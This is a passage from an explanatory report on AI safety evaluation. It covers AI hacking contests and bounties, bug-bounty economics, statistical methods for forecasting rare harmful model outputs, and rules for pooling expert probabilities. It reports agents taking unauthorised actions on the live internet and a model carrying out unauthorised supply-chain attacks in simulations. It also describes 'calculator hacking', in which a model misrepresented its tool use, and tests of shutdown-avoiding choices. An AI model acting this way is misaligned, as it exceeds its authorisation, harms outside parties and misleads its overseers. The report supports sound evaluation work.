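### Whether the crowd beat a single team

In the first contest, Palisade reached the top AI score without outside help. Its Claude Code entry, an off-the-shelf coding agent with a prompt about hacking contests, solved 19 challenges. That was five more than React&Plan solved, so Palisade gained a lot just by trying a second harness of its own. An outside team may have solved the one challenge that Claude Code missed, which would have raised the combined total to 20, but the agents' totals don't show whether any team did.

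The contest was also too easy to show how much extra development work helps. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their harness, while Imperturbable's developer spent 17 hours adapting existing tools, and both agents solved 19 challenges. Four of the seven agents finished one challenge short of the maximum, so even a much better harness could have beaten them by only one challenge.

Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence for inviting outsiders because the agents' scores differed more. If only Palisade had entered, the best AI result would have been 5 challenges out of 62 instead of 20. However, Palisade had not designed its harness to interact with external machines, and CAI's lead could have come entirely from challenges that required this. A second in-house harness might also have closed the gap, and the comparison involves only one outside team.

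Neither contest had a control group. A fair test of crowdsourcing would compare several outside teams with one team that had the same total working time and computing budget. Without that comparison, Palisade's results don't show whether using independent teams helps beyond the extra work they contribute.

The prize pool also understates the cost. Even if CAI's developers had won all $7,500, they would have earned only $15 an hour for their work on the harness. They had also designed it for bug bounties, so the contest benefited from work that the prize alone would not have paid for, and another sponsor may not have that advantage. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the nine startups stayed away because they served particular customers, or could already prove their skill through high rankings in bug bounties. Some of the strongest agents may therefore have been absent, so the best score in each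 contest is a lower bound on what AI agents could do at the time.

### The UK government's bounty

Late in 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute offered to pay outsiders directly for new tests of how well AI agents can act on their own, such as tests of whether a model can copy itself across the internet. It also wanted to buy or license harnesses that would improve the agents' performance, so that its staff would not underestimate the agents.

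Applicants first submitted a test design. If AISI approved it, they received £2,000 for computing and then built the test. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test. AISI received more interest than it had expected and extended the deadline for designs by two weeks, to 14 December. Final submissions were due by 15 March 2025.

At those rates, CAI's 500 hours would have cost between £50,000 and £100,000, many times Palisade's whole prize pool. In return, a sponsor gets a working harness that it can use on future models, while a contest may provide only a score. Contributors also have a better idea of what they will earn. But AISI's staff had to approve each design before anyone built it, so a promising idea that they mistakenly rejected would never have been tested.

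AISI does not appear to have published the results, including what it bought or whether any purchased harness outperformed its own, so the bounty provides no public evidence for or against paying outsiders to improve elicitation.

AISI continued to work on elicitation and to hire outside help. In July 2025 it published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, which its *Science of Evaluations* page lists. The same month it signed a contract with a partner for cyber and autonomy research. The official notice, Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, records 18 bids. A listing with the same title on the procurement website Stotles gives the value as £5 million and the supplier as Rethink Priorities UK. Neither mentions a connection with the bounty.

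### What each extra bug hunter finds

Software companies have much longer experience of paying outsiders through bug bounties, which reward people who report security flaws in a company's products. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that AI developers try similar bounties for bias and safety problems, and Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have since started programmes for AI systems. The data on ordinary software bounties cover far more people than Palisade's contests and help show how much each extra participant adds.

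Suppose each researcher independently has probability p of finding a particular flaw. Once n researchers have looked, the next one adds the flaw to the list only by finding it after everyone else has missed it, which has probability

$$p\,(1-p)^n$$

If p is 10%, the chance of being the first to find the flaw falls from 10% for the first researcher to 1.4% for the twentieth. The same decline applies to every flaw, so in software that doesn't change, each extra researcher should find fewer new flaws than the last.

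In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart and colleagues (2017) studied 35 programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. The number of flaws found grew roughly as the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a doubling of researchers was associated with about 2.1 times as many flaws.

Doubling the number of researchers in a given programme would not necessarily more than double the flaws found. A new programme has many easy flaws, which attract researchers and produce many reports, and both numbers tend to fall later. New researchers may also bring different skills, and companies keep changing their software. Maillart and colleagues found that each individual's finds in a programme soon level off, which suggests that new participants often add more than further work by the same people.

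In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most critical systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the six months after the increase with the eighteen months before it, using 957 flaws reported by 487 researchers.

The total number of flaws rose by 37%, or about 13 a month, but the evidence that higher rewards caused this was weak. The increase in valuable finds was clearer. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.67 a month, and flaws in the most critical systems rose by three a month. Two other Google programmes, whose rewards had not changed, had no significant increase. Wang and colleagues warn that other factors may have contributed. The estimates also have a wide margin of error, because such reports are rare and the data cover only six months.

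Higher rewards didn't work equally well for every kind of flaw. Wang and colleagues calculated the elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in average payment. It was about 1.3 for exceptional reports, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.4. For all flaws of high or critical severity it was 0.24, because their number rose by 55% while the average payment more than tripled.

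About as many new researchers joined each month after the rewards rose as before. The extra valuable flaws came from established researchers and a small group of unusually productive newcomers. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional bug hunters respond to higher pay, while people who notice a flaw by chance as they use a product mostly don't. If the same is true of AI contests, a sponsor could learn more from a prize that attracts two or three professional teams than from one that attracts many hobbyists.

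### How rules affect who enters and what they reveal

Bug bounties normally pay only the first person to report a flaw. If 20 researchers each have a 10% chance of finding it, two of them will find it on average. The expected number of paid reports is 0.88, so about 56% of the two expected reports will be duplicates. A larger crowd makes discovery more likely, but it reduces each researcher's chance of being paid. Researchers therefore have a reason to report quickly, keep half-finished ideas to themselves and move to newly launched programmes.

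Checking the reports also takes work. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) describes how duplicate and invalid reports waste effort, and how researchers can't be sure how a company will judge their findings or what it will pay. Most reports to Google lead to no confirmed flaw. Wang and colleagues say that poor AI-written reports greatly increased reviewers' work in 2025. A company can limit this work by running a private programme for invited researchers only, but it then misses any flaws that others would have found.

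Capture-the-flag contests avoid most of this work, because a computer can easily check a flag. Duplicate solutions aren't a problem either, since every team that solves a challenge gets credit. But entrants have no special reason to attempt what others can't do, and four agents in Palisade's first contest got the same score. A sponsor who wants to find the limits of an ability could offer extra money for challenges that only one team solves.

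A flag also proves that an agent succeeded without showing which part of the harness brought out the ability, and a company that sells its harness may prefer to keep that secret. Some of Palisade's entrants did explain their methods. Imperturbable's developer, for example, had adjusted the prompts to stop the model from guessing flags and to make it inspect each task before choosing a strategy. A sponsor that needs this information can make disclosure a condition of the prize, though this may discourage some of the strongest teams.

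### Hacking tests since 2025

Palisade's results describe particular agents in March 2025, but readers can easily take such results as statements about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined this problem in 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science, but it didn't cover cybersecurity. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

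The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best publicly available model at the time. That gap is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts contained conclusions about "AI" instead of the models tested.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the other dates. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change.

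Older hacking tests are still in use. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses InterCode-CTF to test small models that can run on local computers. The test can still distinguish between small models, but it can no longer measure progress among the leading models, which had solved nearly all of its tasks by the end of 2024.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) states that models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and in 2025 began to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require at least ten years' experience. Palisade's contests that year suggested a time horizon of about an hour. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could sometimes finish AISI's 20-hour network attack. The one-hour and 20-hour figures come from different tasks and different groups of people, so they give only a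 rough idea of the pace of progress.

Harder tests are laborious to build. *BountyBench* (2025) tests agents on attacking and repairing real software systems, and adding a system or task can take tens of hours of manual work. Its checks can still miss faults in an agent's repair. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which grew out of a workshop in April 2026, argues that security agents have advanced faster than the methods for evaluating them, and warns that the tests themselves have security weaknesses.

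More capable agents also make testing riskier. In July 2026, AISI ran a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. If each team in an open contest ran its agent on its own computers, the contest would be harder to secure than AISI's own tests, because the organiser could not directly stop the agents.

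## Estimating failures too rare to observe

One solved challenge is enough to show that an agent has an ability. It is harder to find out how often a model will do something harmful, because the model may pass every test and still fail once in 100,000 uses. Popular models answer billions of queries a day, so even a failure that rare would happen tens of thousands of times daily.

### What a clean record proves

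Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$$

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials the bound is 0.3%, which allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million clean trials, drawn from the same kinds of queries that users will send.

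The bound is only an upper limit, and a single best estimate requires a further assumption. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) follows a common convention of adding half a failure to the count and one trial to the total. For 1,000 trials with no failures, this gives a rate of 0.05%, a sixth of the upper limit.

Drug safety specialists use the rule of three for side effects that no patient in a trial had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. A trial may also record no side effects because nobody looked hard enough, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. If a checker notices only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

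Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar allowance. They audited about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehaviour. Under the rule of three, the ceiling on the rate of any one type would be about 0.0004%, but their ceiling was 0.00286%, almost seven times as high. They assumed that the audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types.

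### A probability for each query

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single response to it shows a given behaviour. Two queries may both get refusals in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion. Pass-or-fail results hide this difference, which the paper uses to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

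They measured elicitation probabilities in three ways. The first, which took the least compute, was to choose one harmful sentence in advance and calculate how likely the model was to write it, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token. This works even if the model never writes the sentence. The second was to calculate the probability of a single key word, given the start of the sentence. The third, which took the most compute, was to sample many responses to each query and count those that contained the key word.

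### Extending the tail

The forecast starts from m test queries. Each elicitation probability p is turned into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises with p and spreads out values that would otherwise crowd together near zero. An elicitation probability of 1% has a score of −1.5, and one in ten billion has a score of −3.1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

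$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

where a and b are constants and a is negative. Jones and colleagues estimate both by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that only one query in n exceeds, Q_ψ(n), and reversing the first step turns it back into a probability, Q_p(n):

$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

(The paper prints the first of these with the sign of b reversed, but the form here follows from the straight line.) Q_p(n) is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

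Under these formulas, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q_p(n) by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, two-thirds of its size. The next two tenfold increases shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%. A tester can make this forecast from 1,000 queries even if none of them comes close to that level of risk.

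The forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line. If the factor were 0.8 instead of two-thirds, the same calculation would give 0.3%. Ten points is a small sample for estimating a slope, and the theoretical case for the Gumbel family is only an analogy with how language models improve predictably with more training, so the method has to be judged by its results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

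Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour.

The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the results for much larger sets. A second group of tests used 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job. These tested whether the model would choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one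 that increased its power or kept it from being shut down.

For comparison, they also used a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The many safe queries largely determine the curve's shape, including its tail. The table gives the average absolute error in base-10 logarithms, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
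|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information: aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel method was clearly better than the log-normal model, but its errors were still large. For aggregate risk, its error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the log-normal model. The Gumbel forecasts of worst-query risk for harmful information were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average.

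Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to believe that an unsafe model is safe. The Gumbel method underestimated the same quantity 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

The low-compute measurement of elicitation probability is also a weak substitute for measuring real harm, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more responses to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for the key word. The average error for worst-query risk fell to 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would work more than half the time.

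No test went beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation, and checking that forecast directly would be too expensive.

### Many small risks

If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i, the aggregate risk is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\approx 1-e^{-n\bar p}$$

where p̄ is the average of the n elicitation probabilities and the approximation holds when all of them are small. Suppose 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. The chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, and with a million such queries it is above 99.99%. A tester who examined the riskiest query would find nothing alarming. Jones and colleagues observed the same pattern in their data, with high aggregate risk even where no query had a high elicitation probability.

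The aggregate risk would also be 63% if a single query had an elicitation probability of 63% and all the others were harmless. A developer could then remove most of the danger by blocking that query. When the risk is spread evenly there is no query to single out, so the developer has to make the model safer in general or check its answers before users see them. An attacker doesn't need a clever query in that case, only a large number of ordinary ones. (This is pass@k with a different query on each attempt.)

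### Newer ways to measure rare failures

Sampling enough responses to measure a very small elicitation probability is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, draw k responses from the altered model, and correct for the alteration:

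$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to response xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge model classifies the response as harmful and 0 if not. A harmful answer that the altered model writes a thousand times as often as the original counts as one thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, this method could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. At that risk level, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

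Small risks of a harmful answer turned out to be common. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when Angell and colleagues took only its most likely response to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 responses per query.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy. They had reworded 309 queries 25 times each and split the results at random, so the evaluation set contained other wordings of almost every unseen query. The unseen set was also only about twice as large as the evaluation set. The test supports the estimates for individual queries but provides little evidence about forecasts for a set a thousand times larger.

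Importance sampling of this kind requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's responses. The method generates prompts from random numbers, keeps those with the most severe results, and searches near them for worse ones. If a tenth of prompts pass one threshold of severity, a tenth of those pass a second, and a tenth of those pass a third, the probability of passing all three is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000.

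Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce extremely long answers. The estimates depend on how the prompts are generated. Eshra and colleagues offer them as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often real users would see the behaviour.

Estimates of rare events can be too low or too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one method, which searches for inputs that trigger the event, often finds none for the rarest events and returns an estimate of zero. Methods based on a model's internal activity tend to overestimate.

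### What can break the extrapolation

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, but small differences in wording can greatly change the estimated risk. When Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful queries without trying to defeat the safeguards, the riskiest of 25 versions raised one query's estimated risk on the model Phi-4 from less than one in a million to 19%.

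The best evidence on real users comes from OpenAI. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last reply with one from a model due for release, and measured how often the new replies showed misbehaviour. They later compared these rates with the model's behaviour after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company has started using the method alongside its other safety checks.

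For GPT-5.4, the worst of 20 forecasts was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched the web. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

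This suggests that ordinary changes in use over a few months need not ruin a forecast. But overall, the simulation did only about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and it was better mainly where rates had changed. These failures were also common enough to observe and count. Williams and colleagues warn that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it even once would be about 10%.

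Users who adapt are a greater problem, because the formula treats queries as independent draws. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not learn from their results. In the example above, the riskiest of 100,000 queries succeeded 1.7% of the time. An attacker who found that query and sent it 100 times would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once, and could also reword the query to improve those odds.

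The tail may change shape beyond the test sample. Suppose a phrase reliably causes a failure and appears in one query out of 50,000. A sample of 1,000 queries would miss it 98% of the time, and in those cases the ten highest scores would not reflect it. The straight line might fit those scores perfectly and still give a forecast that was far too low. New tools can have a similar effect because they allow failures that no past query could have triggered.

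Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found such triggers in simple mathematics questions. They varied the names and numbers in fixed templates and searched for inputs that caused wrong answers. In one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. If that fraction became ten times as common in the questions, the failure rate would be about eight times as high.

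Clustering also lets testers measure a failure rate with fewer runs once they have found some failures. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million would take about ten million runs with ordinary sampling. Kim, Gu and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on inputs that had already caused failures and correcting for the bias. They tested this on failure rates of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures for an estimate.

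## Rules for combining probabilities

Testers can query a model thousands of times, so they can extrapolate from its near-failures. For most catastrophes, an analyst has only a panel's probabilities and must choose a rule for combining them into one number. The choice of rule can affect that number more than the choice of panelists does.

Suppose four specialists put the chance of a disaster in the next ten years at 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 20%. Specialist i gives probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights are equal, each is one quarter.

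### One panel, four answers

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

$$p_{\text{lin}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,p_i$$

For this panel it gives 6.0%. The median lies halfway between the two middle estimates, 1% and 3%, at 2.0%.

The logarithmic pool averages odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds and turns the result back into a probability:

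$$o_{\text{log}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i},\qquad p_{\text{log}}=\frac{o_{\text{log}}}{1+o_{\text{log}}}$$

The four judges' odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0309 and 0.25. The fourth root of their product is 0.0167, which corresponds to a probability of 1.6%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.

Extremising moves a pooled probability further from a starting estimate. The starting estimate is usually 50%, and the analyst raises the pooled odds to a power, a, greater than 1. This moves probabilities below 50% towards 0% and those above 50% towards 100%. With a = 1.5, the panel's odds fall from 0.0167 to 0.0022, which is a probability of 0.22%.

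If the disaster would cost $10 billion, multiplying that cost by each probability gives the expected loss:

| Rule | Pooled probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 6.0% | $600 million |
| Median | 2.0% | $200 million |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.6% | $160 million |
| Logarithmic pool, extremised (a = 1.5) | 0.22% | $22 million |

The highest of the four expected losses is about 28 times the lowest, although all four come from the same judgements. A $180 million safeguard that would prevent the disaster is worth buying under the linear pool or the median, but not under either version of the logarithmic pool.

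The linear pool depends mostly on the highest estimate. Without the judge who said 20%, it would fall from 6.0% to 1.4%. The logarithmic pool is more sensitive to very low estimates. If the judge who said 0.1% had said 0.001%, the logarithmic pool would drop from 1.6% to 0.5%, while the linear pool would hardly change. A single estimate of zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the other judges say.

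### What the mean, the median and the logarithmic pool assume

The linear pool is right when the analyst is unsure which judge's model of the world is correct. Suppose that exactly one of the four specialists has the right model and that each is equally likely to be that person. The chance of the disaster is then the average of their four figures, or 6.0%. The specialist who said 20% has a one-in-four chance of being right, which contributes five of those six percentage points.

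The median has no comparable derivation, but it protects against a judge who misread the question or wants to influence the result. The 20% judge could have said 90% without changing the median. But it also discards a warning from a judge who has good grounds for concern.

The logarithmic pool suits judges who began with the same prior, meaning their probability before seeing any evidence, and then updated it. Evidence multiplies odds, so a judge who observes something ten times as likely when a disaster is coming as when it isn't should multiply the odds of disaster by ten. Averaging the logarithms of the odds therefore averages the strength of the judges' evidence and counts their shared prior once, even if the analyst doesn't know what that prior was.

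This rule also gives the same answer whether the specialists update on new evidence before their answers are pooled or the analyst updates the pooled figure afterwards. Suppose all four specialists learn of that tenfold observation. The logarithmic pool rises to 14% in either order. The linear pool gives 26% if the specialists update first and 39% if the analyst pools first.

### Judges with different evidence

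Averaging judges' evidence understates the total when each judge has seen something different. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. A judge who sees the flip should put the probability that the coin is two-headed at 2/3, because the two-headed coin is twice as likely as the fair one to land heads.

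Suppose two judges both say 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the right combined answer is still 2/3. If they watched separate flips of the same coin, the two heads give odds of 4 to 1, so the right answer is 4/5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the forecasts can't be right in both.

A more general version of extremising covers both cases. Let o₀ be the odds that everyone started from:

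$$o=o_0\left(\frac{o_{\text{log}}}{o_0}\right)^{a}$$

When a = 1, this is the logarithmic pool, which is right for judges who saw the same flip. If n equally weighted judges have evidence that is independent once the truth is fixed, setting a = n adds up all their evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. For the two coin-watchers, o₀ is 1 and a is 2, which gives the odds of 4 to 1. Real panels usually share some of their evidence, so the right value of a should often lie between 1 and n.

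Satopää and colleagues built a model to work out where. They treat all the information about an event as a large pool of small particles, some of which count in favour of the event and the rest against it. The event happens if the favourable ones outweigh the others. Each forecaster sees a share δ of the pool and reports the probability that follows from that share:

$$p_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{X_i}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)$$

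Here Xᵢ is the sum of the particles that forecaster i sees, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A forecaster who sees nothing says 50%, and one who sees almost everything says something near 0% or 100%.

In the simplest version, all N forecasters see equal shares, and any two of them have a fraction λ of their information in common. The best combined forecast then starts from an average on the probit scale, which is the scale produced by reversing Φ and which behaves much like log-odds. The model multiplies that average by

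$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\sqrt{1-\delta\gamma}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{N}{(N-1)\lambda+1}$$

Suppose four forecasters each see 20% of the information and their average forecast is 60%. If they all have the same information, the multiplier is 1 and the answer remains 60%. If each forecaster shares half their information with each of the others, the multiplier is 1.7 and the answer is 67%. If they share none, the multiplier is 8 and the answer is 98%. Extremising is therefore most useful for a panel whose members know a lot but know different things, and least useful for close colleagues.

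### The test on Good Judgment Project forecasts

Satopää and colleagues tested the model on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of people for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts came from 44 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in such tournaments, and covered 123 events, such as a partial withdrawal of French troops from Mali. Each event had 17 to 34 forecasts.

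The model estimated δ and λ separately for each event, using only the forecasts. Well-informed forecasters should give probabilities far from 50%, and forecasters with the same information should give similar probabilities, so the forecasts' distance from 50% and their spread provide some information about both δ and λ.

| Combined forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.132 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.128 |
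| Probit average | 0.128 |
| Partial-information model | 0.123 |

A constant forecast of 19%, the share of the events that happened, would have scored 0.152. The partial-information model was better calibrated than the averages and better at separating events that happened from those that did not. But it beat the logarithmic pool by only 0.005, on one set of 123 events. Satopää and colleagues present the test as an illustration of the method, not a thorough evaluation.

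They also report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremising. They attribute this to the forecasters being well informed and working in groups, so that they have mostly used the same evidence. A panel of specialists who read the same papers may also need little extremising.

### Why 50% is a poor starting point for rare events

The model assumes that the event has a 50% chance before anyone has any information. Satopää and colleagues chose this prior as the least informative and left others to later work. It is a poor choice for a catastrophe, because people with no specific information about a given pandemic or explosion still know that such events are rare.

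Suppose four judges know only that a certain kind of disaster happens in about 1% of decades, and all four answer about 1%. The pooled answer should also be about 1%. Extremising from 50% pushes it towards zero, as if the distance between 50% and 1% were evidence against the disaster.

The panel of four specialists shows how much the starting point matters. Its logarithmic pool is 1.6%, and in every row below a = 1.5:

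| Starting estimate | Extremised probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22% |
| 5% | 0.93% |
| 1% | 2.1% |
| 0.1% | 6.4% |

If the judges started from a prior of 1%, their evidence on balance raised the probability, so extremising should raise it further. Extremising away from 50% would wrongly lower it. The analyst therefore needs to know the judges' prior, and the judges may disagree about it when the event is unprecedented.

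Tournament results help little with this choice, because Brier scores barely distinguish between small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, the penalties for forecasts of 1.6% and 0.22% differ by only about 0.0003, although the first implies more than seven times the expected loss. Satopää and colleagues had to change forecasts of 0% to 0.1%, because the logarithm of zero odds is infinite. This adjustment hardly matters in a tournament, but it could determine the result on a question where serious estimates fall below 0.1%.

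### Weighting judges by their answers to known questions

All of these calculations gave the judges equal weight. According to *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), this is how Galton combined the ox estimates, and weighted pools came later as a more flexible alternative. An analyst who wants to use unequal weights needs evidence about which judges deserve more weight.

Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed a method for this, usually called the classical model. Before the experts answer the questions of interest, they answer a set of seed questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each seed question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

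These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Let pₖ be these expected shares, sₖ the shares actually observed and N the number of seed questions. The calibration score comes from the statistic

$$T=2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

which is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones exactly and grows as they diverge. The score itself is a p-value, the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by luck. A high score is good.

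The information score rewards narrow answers. Let rᵢₖ be the fraction of the plausible range for question i that lies in bin k, where the plausible range covers all the experts' values and the true answer, plus a 10% margin on each side. The score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}$$

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

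Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions whose plausible answers range from 0 to 100. The cautious expert gives the values 20, 50 and 80 for every question. All ten true answers fall between 20 and 80, five on each side of 50, so this expert's calibration score is 0.55. The overconfident expert gives 40, 50 and 60, but three true answers fall below 40 and three above 60, so this expert's calibration score is 0.0018. The overconfident expert's information score is five times as high (1.15 against 0.23), but the cautious expert still gets 98% of the weight.

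Calibration scores vary far more between experts than information scores do, so they largely determine the weights. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, their term for well calibrated by this test.

The classical model then combines the experts' distributions with a linear pool. Many analysts average the experts' percentiles instead, which can give a very different result. If one expert is sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 10 and another is sure that it lies between 90 and 100, a linear pool with equal weights gives each range a 50% chance. Averaging the percentiles puts the quantity between 45 and 55, which both experts consider impossible. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) cites a check in which averaged percentiles failed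 the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of the same 33 studies.

### The dispute over Cooke's weights

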